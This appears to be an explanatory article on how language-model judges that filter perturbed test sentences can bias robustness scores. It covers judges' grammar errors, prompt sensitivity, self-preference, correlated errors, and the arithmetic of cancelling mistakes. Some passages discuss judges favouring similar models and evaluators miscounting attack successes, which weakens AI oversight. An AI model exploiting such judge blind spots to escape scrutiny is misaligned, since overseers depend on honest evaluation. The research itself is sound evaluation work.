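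Many sentences are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and a graded answer can reflect this. Linguists consider "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" marginal, for example. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) asked an early 2023 version of ChatGPT about 2,355 sentences covering 148 grammatical contrasts. In one experiment it rated each sentence against a reference sentence with a score of 100, in another it rated sentences on a seven-point scale, and in a third it chose between two sentences. Its agreement with linguists ranged from 73% to 95%, with an overall estimate of 89%.

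That agreement was measured on contrasts rather than individual sentences. In the experiment with the reference sentence, Qiu and colleagues collected 50 ratings of every sentence and checked whether the better group in each contrast had the higher ratings. Averaging so many ratings hides many individual errors. The result shows that a model's ratings contain information about grammar, but not that keeping every sentence rated five or higher would select the right ones.

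The headline experiment gives another reason to prefer ratings. Lu and colleagues found no consistent bias in the models' ratings relative to human ratings of the same headlines, but a clear negative bias in the two-way answers. If this also holds for grammar, evaluators would do better to ask for a rating and apply their own cut-off than to ask for a yes or no, which leaves the cut-off to the model. They would still need human judgements to set the cut-off.

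### Changing the wording of the question

A robustness test checks whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes, and the filter's own question can be tested the same way. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote five versions of each judging prompt and gave them to five models. One of their yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a reply in a conversation is understandable, is close to the "meaningful" half of the filter. The original question was "Is the response understandable?", and one rewording used the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend".

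On this task, agreement between a model's verdicts under the five wordings averaged only 0.31 on a version of kappa for several judges, ranging from 0.15 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.60 for gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, agreement was 0.89, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between wordings. Agreement among ten human annotators who worked from the different wordings averaged 0.80 across tasks.

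On yes-or-no tasks in the same study, though, the original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, and Subasic and colleagues consider it hardly worthwhile to combine several wordings for them. This high agreement and the low kappa can both be right if most replies in the sample were understandable, since kappa is unstable when nearly all the verdicts are yes. But the few verdicts that change are the ones that matter in a filter, because its purpose is to find the minority of bad sentences.

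The rewordings were also not perfectly equivalent. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to the original question and no to the new one may be right both times. Annotators rated how far pairs of prompts asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which leaves some room for real differences. Replacing "meaningful" with "natural" or "coherent" likewise changes the standard somewhat, so a different set of sentences will probably pass.

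The problem persists in newer models, and a longer, more careful prompt doesn't necessarily prevent it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompt designs for model judges and reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 99.6% with the basic prompt to 83.5% with a long one, while that of GPT-5.5 fell only from 100% to 98%.

Negative wording is a more predictable problem. Hasan and colleagues compared questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with otherwise identical ones containing "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with the single-word negatives and 17.5% right with the "not" versions, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a yes is ambiguous even between people. The five positive wordings, such as "Is it true that ...?" and "Does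 it follow that ...?", all gave an accuracy between 67.6% and 71.4% when the researchers pooled the models.

### Explaining the rule first

A prompt can also supply the knowledge that the judgement requires. Scheinberg and colleagues had one model write a short explanation of a grammatical rule, then put it before the question of which sentence in a pair was more acceptable. They tested this on the kinds of BLiMP pair that GPT-4o had done worst on.

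The explanation helped only when it was about the right rule. GPT-4o chose correctly 90.2% of the time with the relevant explanation, 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated rule, and 77.8% when the prompt explained all the rules at once, like a textbook. GPT-3.5 also did best with the relevant explanation, at 72.5%, compared with 64.1% for the unrelated one and 61.3% for the textbook. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the relevant explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.2%.

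Explaining a grammar rule in the prompt suits a filter in which the evaluators know what could have gone wrong. If a program changes singular nouns to plural ones, the likely fault is a verb that no longer agrees, and the prompt can explain agreement. An explanation is less useful for random word insertions, which might break almost any rule, because the evaluators would have to explain nearly all of them. Explaining only one rule might also make the judge more likely to miss other faults. The experiment couldn't show this, because the sentences in each pair differed in only one respect. It also always asked for a choice between two sentences, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would reduce a bias toward answering yes.

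### Reading grammar from a model's internal activity

Since a model's answers may misrepresent what it has learned, researchers can try to examine its internal state instead. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from the numbers inside a model as it finishes reading the sentence. The researchers trained the probe on ordinary sentences from newspapers and books and on damaged versions of them, then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled.

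Sentence probability was less accurate outside minimal pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, probability picked the right sentence in 78% of BLiMP pairs. When the researchers instead compared a random good sentence with a random bad one, the good sentence had the higher probability only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probe got 84% of the pairs and 76% of the random comparisons right. On CoLA, a collection of individually labelled sentences, the probe got about 81% of random comparisons right, compared with 69% for probability.

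The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". This is desirable in a detector of grammar, and it suggests that models represent grammar and plausibility partly separately. It also means that a probe could replace only the grammar half of the usual question. Evaluators would need another way to check meaning, since a grammar probe should accept "The acting is diagonal".

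The study also compared the probe with a yes-or-no prompt that included worked examples. The probe was more accurate for all six models on every dataset. But none of the six had instruction training, and the smaller ones could barely do the prompted task. In experiments by Ide and colleagues, instruction training raised Llama 3's accuracy from 73.6% to 88.9%, so the probe's advantage may be much smaller with the instruction-trained models that people would use as judges.

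Probes need access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and each model needs its own trained probe. A probe built on the tested model also wouldn't be an independent judge, and it wouldn't support the argument that the model has failed by its own standard, because a probe's favourable reading isn't part of the model's output.

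## Whether the judge and the tested model fail on the same sentences

How much a judge's mistakes distort the measured failure rate depends on which sentences it gets wrong. Suppose a test contains 1,000 valid sentences and the tested model fails on 200 of them, a failure rate of 20%. If a judge wrongly discards 100 sentences at random, about 180 failures remain among 900 sentences. The rate is still about 20%, so the test is slightly less precise but not biased. If a second judge also discards 100 sentences, but the model fails on 80 of them, only 120 failures remain and the rate drops to 13.3%. Both judges wrongly reject 10% of the valid sentences, so their accuracy alone wouldn't show which one had distorted the score.

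False acceptances can also bias the measured failure rate. The rate is too high if the judge keeps nonsense sentences that the tested model gets wrong, and too low if the judge keeps ones that the model gets right.

### Reasons to expect an overlap

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a construction that is rare in that text will be unfamiliar to most of them. A judge may therefore reject as unnatural the sentences that the tested model would misread. But even a model that judges its own test sentences needn't reject every one it gets wrong. In *Hallucination-R1*, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 approved many rewordings that it then answered wrongly.

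Rare words are one plausible cause. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare versions include sentences such as "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman." All seven base models (models without instruction training) assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their accuracy in giving the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

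The larger losses came on sentence pairs that require knowing how a particular word behaves. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't take an object. On one set of passive sentences like these, accuracy based on the score for "Yes" fell by an average of 15.1 points, with similar losses in all six models compared. A judge and a tested model that share this weakness could fail on the same sentences.

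On the kinds of pair where the models' accuracy had fallen, people also struggled, and their share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with very rare ones. The models' accuracy still fell by 4.2 points on the pairs that at least two of three people got right. So the models do have some weakness of their own, but it is smaller than their scores alone suggest.

### Model judges compared with panels of people

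The most direct evidence that the judge and the tested model fail on some of the same sentences comes from minimal-pair benchmarks. Some of their labels don't match speakers' judgments, so benchmark builders ask people to check which sentence in each pair is acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines what happens when language models do the checking.

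The comparison used two collections of sentence pairs with published individual human judgements. About 20 crowd workers judged each of 348 English pairs from BLiMP, and 12 native speakers judged each of 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a similar benchmark for Quebec French. A pair is called rejected here if no more than half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable, and supported otherwise. People rejected 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs.

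Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair in two ways, making six judges. In forced choice, the model saw both sentences and picked the better one, and the pair was flagged if the pick went against the label. In rating, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and the pair was flagged unless the sentence labelled acceptable scored higher. A majority vote of the three forced-choice judges served as a seventh judge.

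To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu put each pair's human judges in random order, treated the first one, three or five as a panel, and used the rest as the standard. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the English results.

| Judge | Agreement with the remaining people | Share of rejected pairs it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
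| Three people | 0.919 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Models, forced choice | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.21–0.36 |
| Models, rating | 0.812–0.901 | 0.38–0.52 | 0.09–0.19 |

The forced-choice models agreed with people more often than a panel of five did, but they caught only about two to four of the 19 rejected pairs. They nearly always chose the benchmark's label, which produces high agreement when about 95% of the labels are right. One person caught nearly half of the rejected pairs, but most people supported the label on 84% of the pairs that person flagged, so one person's verdicts would also be a poor basis for a filter.

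F1 combines the last two columns into one score, which is high only if a judge catches most of the rejected pairs and raises few false alarms. In English, six of the seven model judges had a lower F1 than one person. The exception, Gemini's ratings, scored 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. But with only 19 rejected pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between Gemini and three people runs from −0.304 to +0.150, so we can't tell from the English data which of the two is better. The forced-choice models did better in Quebec French, where they caught 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs, compared with 50% for one person.

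### Whether the filter removes the hard pairs

Tang and Qu then ran ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both collections. They chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter because it had the best English F1. They preregistered the analysis, fixing their measures and criteria before scoring any of the ten models. They would claim bias only if the supported pairs that the filter flagged were at least two percentage points harder for the models than those it accepted, and if removing all the flagged pairs raised accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

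Both conditions held. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs that people supported than on the accepted ones. Filtering raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than random removal did. The flagged pairs were also harder in all 70 combinations of tested model and judge.

The two sentences in one French pair describe a painter who makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolour, and differ only in whether these are called "matériaux" or "médiums". Eleven of the 12 Quebec speakers chose "matériaux", the word in the sentence labelled acceptable, perhaps because "médiums" sounded like a borrowing from English. Eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums", and all seven model judges flagged the pair. Deleting it would remove an item that most of the tested models got wrong even though nearly all the speakers got it right.

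A later replication used 756 Dutch pairs from a benchmark called BLiMP-NL. Tang and Qu kept the same filter, tested models and criteria, and fixed the whole procedure before any model saw the data. Flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder than accepted ones, and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal. Native speakers had rated the Dutch sentences one at a time instead of choosing between them, so support means something slightly different in the last column of this table:

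| | English | Quebec French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 348 | 1,693 | 756 |
| Pairs people rejected | 19 | 112 | 38 |
| Supported pairs the main filter flagged | 23 | 341 | 50 |
| How much harder those were (points) | 15.7 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Accuracy after model filtering minus accuracy after human filtering (points) | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.1 |

The 18.9-point figure mostly reflects Quebec French. Tang and Qu weighted the two languages by the number of supported pairs that the filter flagged, which gives French 94% of the weight. The English gap of 15.7 points is nearly as large, but its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 28.9. The individual models' scores imply that filtering raised accuracy by about six points in French and two in English.

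The bottom row is the most useful for choosing between a model and people as the filter. Human filtering also raises scores, because the models do badly on pairs with doubtful labels. In English and Dutch, the models' average accuracy was almost the same with either filter. The model filter made the test easier than the human filter did only in French, where it removed 426 pairs. People had rejected only 85 of those, and the model filter kept 27 other pairs that people had rejected.

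Some of the gap in difficulty would appear even if a person were the judge, because pairs that divide people tend to be hard for models. Tang and Qu checked this by using one person's verdict to flag pairs and other people's to decide which pairs were supported. The flagged pairs were 13.7 points harder than the rest, compared with 19.5 for the main filter. The difference of 5.8 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.1, is a better estimate of what is peculiar to the model's judgement than the full gap of 18.9. Compared with a panel of three people, the main filter showed no excess, but the forced-choice judges showed an excess of 5.8 to 10.5 points. The Dutch results were in the same direction as the comparison with one person, but the interval excluded zero for only one of the seven judges.

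They also tried a yes-or-no question, which is closer to the format of a self-judgement filter. They gave the judge the benchmark's label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. The gap in difficulty was then 14.2 to 18.9 points in the first two languages, and the amount by which it exceeded the gap for one person's flags was small enough that it could be due to chance.

At most two of the 45 pairs among the ten models swapped places in the ranking under any filter, so the bias mainly affects how close the models appear to be to mastering grammar. The largest tested model had 9 billion parameters, and bigger ones may make fewer of these errors or different ones. The study is also correlational, so it shows that the judges' flags and the models' failures coincide on supported pairs, but not whether rare words, shared training text or something else causes this.

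### From minimal pairs to perturbed sentences

The study's judges and tested models did almost the same task. A judge flagged a pair when it failed to prefer the sentence labelled acceptable, and a tested model failed when it assigned the other sentence a higher probability, so some overlap was to be expected. The overlap is probably smaller in a robustness test where the judge decides whether a film review is good English and the tested model decides whether it is favourable. The tested model can misclassify a natural review because of sarcasm, or correctly classify a garbled one because it contains the word "superb".

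A flag also differs from a rejection. The rating judges flagged a pair even if both sentences got the same score, so a judge that rated both "matériaux" and "médiums" as perfectly acceptable would have flagged the pair. A filter that checks whether each sentence is meaningful and grammatical would keep both. Tang and Qu reached the same conclusions when they stopped counting ties as flags, but their judges still compared two sentences, while a judge of perturbed sentences usually scores one sentence against a threshold.

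None of the three judges was among the ten tested models, so the study doesn't measure how well a model judges its own test sentences. Using the same model in both roles could increase the overlap in failures, because the judge and the tested model would have the same gaps in knowledge. It could also change the rankings, which may have stayed stable here because all ten models were tested on the same filtered sentences.

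A judge can agree with people over 90% of the time and still make its mistakes on the sentences that are hardest for the tested models. Evaluators who report only agreement can't rule this out. The size of the effect in a robustness test is unknown, because no published study appears to have measured how often a model that filters its own test sentences discards valid perturbed ones on which it would have failed.

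### When a model also writes the test

In some tests, such as SelfPrompt, the tested model also writes the perturbed sentences. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of combining such roles in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations.

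Averaged over the four languages, each of the three models came first on its own benchmark, ranking between 0.26 and 0.55 places higher than on the benchmarks made by the other two. The advantage fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places when an independent program scored the translations. Writing the test therefore seems to help a model even when it doesn't mark the answers, and marking them adds to the advantage.

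Part of the reason is that the texts were poor. Among the Aymara and Bemba texts, 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's contained long runs of repeated phrases. A model translated its own defective texts better than the other models did. Similarly, in a robustness test, the tested model could write an odd sentence, approve it and answer it correctly, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

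This advantage should be much smaller in English. Xu and colleagues expect a model's writing habits to matter less in major languages. They chose languages with little training text because models translate the major ones so well that differences are hard to measure. SelfPrompt also instructs the model to write sentences that cause errors, which works against any advantage from familiar wording.

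### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, could cause false acceptances when the tested model writes the perturbations. It matters less when a program swaps or inserts words.

Studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judge in a medical evaluation ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names hardly affected this. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made the selections they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score,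 whether or not the label was true. A filter prompt should therefore not mention who wrote the sentence.

Much of what looks like self-preference may be confusion about hard questions. A model that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may be favouring itself, or it may not know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still prefers the wrong answer about as often, it can't be because the judge wrote it.

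Across 37,448 comparisons, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining tenth was spread unevenly. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 19.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no difference.

For a self-judgement filter, the 89.6% is more worrying than the remainder, because it suggests that a model judges badly on the questions it also answers badly, no matter who wrote the text. This overlap biases a robustness test even when someone else writes the sentences. The comparison is imperfect because these judges were choosing between answers, and a model can correctly judge that a question is good English without being able to answer it.

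Familiar wording explains only part of the remaining preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference was still clear in programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference), but was nearly absent in health questions, at 1.03.

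### Noticing a wrong word in one's own text

A self-judgement filter relies on the model to flag faulty sentences. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models do this unprompted when a program tampers with their own writing. In the test, 19 open models answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials.

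For every model, the swaps made the words that followed harder to predict than in an unaltered answer. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Far fewer, between 1% and 46%, contained a remark about the odd word, and fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced. One model listed the odd word "rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, then apologised for it as its own mistake.

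The models that the odd word disrupted most were not the ones that commented on it most often. Unpredictability rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the word in 13% of its replies. It rose one third as much in Qwen2.5-14B, which commented in 46%. Evidently, a sentence can disrupt a model without the model flagging it. If the same were true in a filter, a model judging its own test sentences would keep some that it can't handle. The valid ones would correctly count as failures, but the nonsense ones would inflate the failure rate.

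That is only weak evidence that a filter would miss swapped words. Nobody had asked the models to check their text, and a direct question would surely produce more objections. The program also kept replacing "the" in whatever the model wrote next, including its remarks about the problem, which made it hard for the model to explain the problem coherently. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and a panel of three language models, rather than people, classified the replies.

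### Using a judge from another developer

Using a different company's model as the judge removes self-preference and ensures that the judge and the tested model are not the same, but it leaves the errors that models have in common. In the grammar study, the main filter came from Google, as did only one of the ten tested models, Gemma-2-9B. Sharing a developer with the filter made no visible difference, as Gemma-2-9B was 18.3 points worse on flagged pairs, close to the average of 18.9 for all ten models.

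*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a larger comparison, which covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models shared the most errors, even across developers.

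A judge's similarity to the tested model also affects its verdicts. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

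The overlap appears to be strongest among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. These figures imply that when one of the three is wrong about an item, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

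The correlation between leading models and small open ones was 0.07. The small models were right only 66% of the time, so using one as a judge would reduce shared errors but add many more errors overall. If false rejections followed the same pattern and a leading model truly failed on 8% of valid sentences, its measured failure rate would be about 3.5% with another leading model as the judge. With a small judge, the measured rate would be about 6.6%, which is closer to the truth, but the filter would discard a third of the valid sentences. Judging whether a sentence makes sense is easier than choosing between two responses, so the real figures would be different, but an accurate judge can still bias a test more than a poor one.

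Combining several judges helps less than one might hope. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models from several developers check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, which the researchers call agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

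A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, which is more than independent errors would produce. If each of 14 judges independently had a 25% chance of catching an invalid comment, at least half of them would catch it only about 4% of the time. The judges evidently tended to catch the same comments and miss the same ones. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised the share caught to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid comments were still accepted.

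A judge that accepts nearly everything leaves most of the bad sentences in the test. This differs from the problem in the grammar study, because such a judge discards too few valid sentences to hide many failures. Jain and colleagues studied only feedback on code, which is harder to check than a sentence, so a model asked about grammar may well catch more than a quarter of the errors.

Even a different kind of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised scoring models from two vendors and reports that both kinds tended to be wrong in the same places. Some of this overlap may come from the human standard, for example where the raters disagreed or followed unwritten conventions. The study couldn't separate this from habits the models learned in training.

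When a model writes its own test, a judge from another developer is still a sensible choice because it avoids the advantage a model gets from grading its own work. For errors that models share, Tang and Qu recommend the more expensive option of having people review the items a model flags, instead of deleting them, because many are valid and hard for the models.

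## How wrong verdicts change the robustness score

Suppose a program generates 1,000 candidate sentences, 600 valid and 400 invalid. The tested model fails on 120 of the valid sentences and 240 of the invalid ones. Its true failure rate is 120/600, or 20%, because only valid sentences belong in the test. With no filter, the measured rate would be 360/1,000, or 36%. With a perfect judge, it would be 20%, but a real judge's mistakes can make it too high or too low.

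### Keeping invalid sentences

Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, a the share of valid candidates that the judge accepts, and b the share of invalid candidates that it accepts. The tested model fails on a share r of the valid sentences and a share s of the invalid ones. If the judge's verdicts within each group have nothing to do with whether the tested model fails, the measured failure rate is

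R = (v·a·r + (1 − v)·b·s) / (v·a + (1 − v)·b)

The denominator is the share of candidates that the judge keeps. The numerator is the share that the judge keeps and the tested model fails on.

Take a lenient judge that accepts 95% of valid sentences and 30% of invalid ones. It keeps 570 valid sentences with 114 failures and 120 invalid sentences with 72 failures. The measured rate is 186/690, or 27.0%, seven points too high. A shorter form of the equation shows where the seven points come from:

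R = r + q·(s − r)

Here q, the share of kept sentences that are invalid, is 120/690, or 17.4%. The tested model's failure rate is 40 points higher on invalid sentences than on valid ones, so including the invalid sentences raises the measured failure rate by 0.174 × 40 = 7.0 points over the rate on valid sentences alone.

Discarding valid sentences at random makes this worse, because the invalid ones then make up a larger share of the test. If the lenient judge accepted only half of the valid sentences, 300 would remain, including 60 failures, and the measured failure rate would rise to 132/420, or 31.4%.

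The measured failure rate is too high only if the model fails more often on invalid sentences than on valid ones, which seems to be usual. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, people rewrote film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier. If the published ratings hold for all the reviews, the classifier failed on about 38% of the rewrites that kept the original sentiment and about 80% of those that didn't.

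*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a smaller difference in the same direction. After a synonym swap, readers chose the same sentiment as before for 85% of the original examples, but for 71% of the altered examples on which the swap had changed the model's prediction.

If the model instead fails less often on the invalid sentences, keeping them makes it look more robust than it is.

The measured failure rate also depends on the share of valid candidates, which varies with the kind of perturbation. In an evaluation of *perturber*, Llama 3.3 70B judged that all formatting changes preserved the meaning, but only 74% of word changes did. People found only 39% of the sentences in Moradi and Samwald's riskier batch usable as they stood. Suppose these figures are the shares of valid candidates, the true failure rate is always 20%, and the lenient judge does the filtering. The measured rate would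 be 20.0% for formatting changes, 24.0% for word changes and 33.2% for the riskier batch, so the model would seem most fragile against the perturbations that produced the smallest share of valid sentences.

### Discarding the sentences the model fails on

The lenient judge accepts valid sentences at the same rate whether or not the tested model fails on them. A model judge may not. In the grammar study by Tang and Qu, for example, filtering with a model raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than random removal did. To allow for this, the single rate a has to become two rates: a₁ for valid sentences that the tested model handles correctly, and a₂ for valid sentences that it fails on. The measured rate is then

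R = (v·r·a₂ + (1 − v)·b·s) / (v·(1 − r)·a₁ + v·r·a₂ + (1 − v)·b)

Suppose a strict judge accepts 98% of the valid sentences that the model handles, 70% of the valid sentences that the model fails on, and 5% of the invalid sentences. The table also includes a mixed judge, which accepts valid sentences at the same rates but accepts 16.8% of the invalid ones. Fractional sentence counts are averages over many such tests.

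| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled valid sentences kept, of 480 | 456 | 470.4 | 470.4 |
| Failed valid sentences kept, of 120 | 114 | 84 | 84 |
| Invalid sentences kept, of 400 | 120 | 20 | 67.2 |
| Failures on those invalid sentences | 72 | 12 | 40.3 |
| All failures / all sentences kept | 186/690 | 96/574.4 | 124.3/621.6 |
| Measured failure rate | 27.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
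| Verdicts that are correct | 85.0% | 93.4% | 88.7% |

The strict judge has the most correct verdicts, but its measured rate is 3.3 points too low. The mixed judge makes more mistakes and gives exactly the right rate, because its two kinds of error cancel out. They cancel whenever

(1 − v)·b·(s − r) = v·r·(1 − r)·(a₁ − a₂)

In the example this is 0.4 × b × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.28, so b has to be 0.168. There is no reason to expect the two sides to balance, because one depends on how often the judge accepts nonsense and the other on how often it rejects sentences that are hard for the tested model.

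Even when the two kinds of wrong verdict balance out in the score, the test includes invalid sentences and leaves out valid ones. Under the mixed judge, 40 of the failures, about a third, come from invalid sentences, and 36 of the 120 genuine failures are missing. Developers who used the test to find out what the model gets wrong would spend time on the false failures and miss some of the genuine ones.

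The balance also breaks when the tested model changes. Suppose a new version fails on only 60 of the 600 valid sentences, so its true failure rate is 10%, and everything else stays the same. The mixed judge would give 82.3/638.4, or 12.9%. The measured rate has fallen by only about a third, although the true rate has halved.

### A real case of cancelling errors

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators that decide whether an attack has made a model produce a harmful response. They rate a model's outputs, not its test sentences, but missed successes and false ones combine into a total in the same way. People counted 48 successes among 1,040 responses. The totals below follow from the published numbers of errors for four of the evaluators:

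| Evaluator | Real successes missed | False successes added | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| Matching of set phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |

OpenAI Moderation's total is closest to the human count of 48, but its agreement with human judgments was the lowest of the eight evaluators, with a kappa of 0.21. Only 13 of the 58 attacks it counted as successful really were. Llama Guard 3 found 45 of the 48 real successes, but its total is further off because it had few misses to offset its false alarms. Anyone who chose an evaluator by comparing its attack success rate with the human rate would therefore choose OpenAI Moderation.

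The choice of cut-off can make a judge's overall success rate match the human rate even when some of its verdicts are wrong. One judge in the study rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human rate, but kappa was only 0.65. If both rates cover all 1,040 responses, the judge must have missed about 16 real successes and counted about 16 false ones. Counting only ratings of 5, as some studies do, gave a rate of 1.3%.

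### Comparing models that filter their own tests

Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 20%, and each filters the same 1,000 candidates for its own test. If the first judges like the lenient judge and the second like the strict judge, their published failure rates will be 27.0% and 16.7%. The first will seem to fail 1.6 times as often as the second, though they are equally robust.

Confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they account for chance in which sentences were in the test but not for the judge's mistakes. The 95% intervals run from 23.6% to 30.3% and from 13.7% to 19.8%, so they don't overlap and neither includes 20%. Generating ten times as many candidates would only narrow them around the same wrong figures.

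Publishing the counts helps a little, because if one model accepts 69% of the candidates and another accepts 57% of the same ones, at least one of them must be making mistakes. But the reported figures can't show whether wrong verdicts contributed to the 186 failures among 690 kept sentences. The same figures could come from a perfect judge that kept 690 valid candidates and a model that really does fail on 27% of them.

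Giving every model the same sentences avoids unequal tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, for example, uses one filtered set of 4,473 tests for all four of its models, from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to the small phi4-mini. The shared set may still contain bad sentences and lack good ones, so the absolute failure rates can be wrong, but differences between the models' scores no longer come from differences in filtering. All ten models in Tang and Qu's study took the same filtered test, and the rankings hardly changed.

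A shared test can still be unfair if the judge resembles some of the tested models more than others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines a related method, using one model to select the hardest items for a test. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model selected the items. The selected items could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the selector. On two entailment datasets, the strongest selectors pushed every model's accuracy to between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank considerably.

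A judge that rejects hard but valid sentences would make the test unusually easy for models closely related to it. If one of the tested models judges the sentences in a shared test, that model is likely to benefit most.

### What happens to rejected sentences

So far, the evaluators have deleted every rejected sentence, but some filters, such as PromptAttack's, restore the original sentence instead. If the tested model answers all the originals correctly, the 310 sentences the lenient judge rejected count as correct answers, and the failure rate drops from 27.0% to 18.6% (186/1,000).

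This figure measures something different from the true rate of 20%, although it looks closer to it. A perfect judge would reject 400 sentences, and restoring the originals would then give 120/1,000, or 12.0%. The lenient judge's 18.6% is therefore 6.6 points too high, and the strict judge's 9.6% would be 2.4 points too low. Restoring originals also makes a model look more robust whenever the program writes bad candidates, because every rejection becomes a correct answer.

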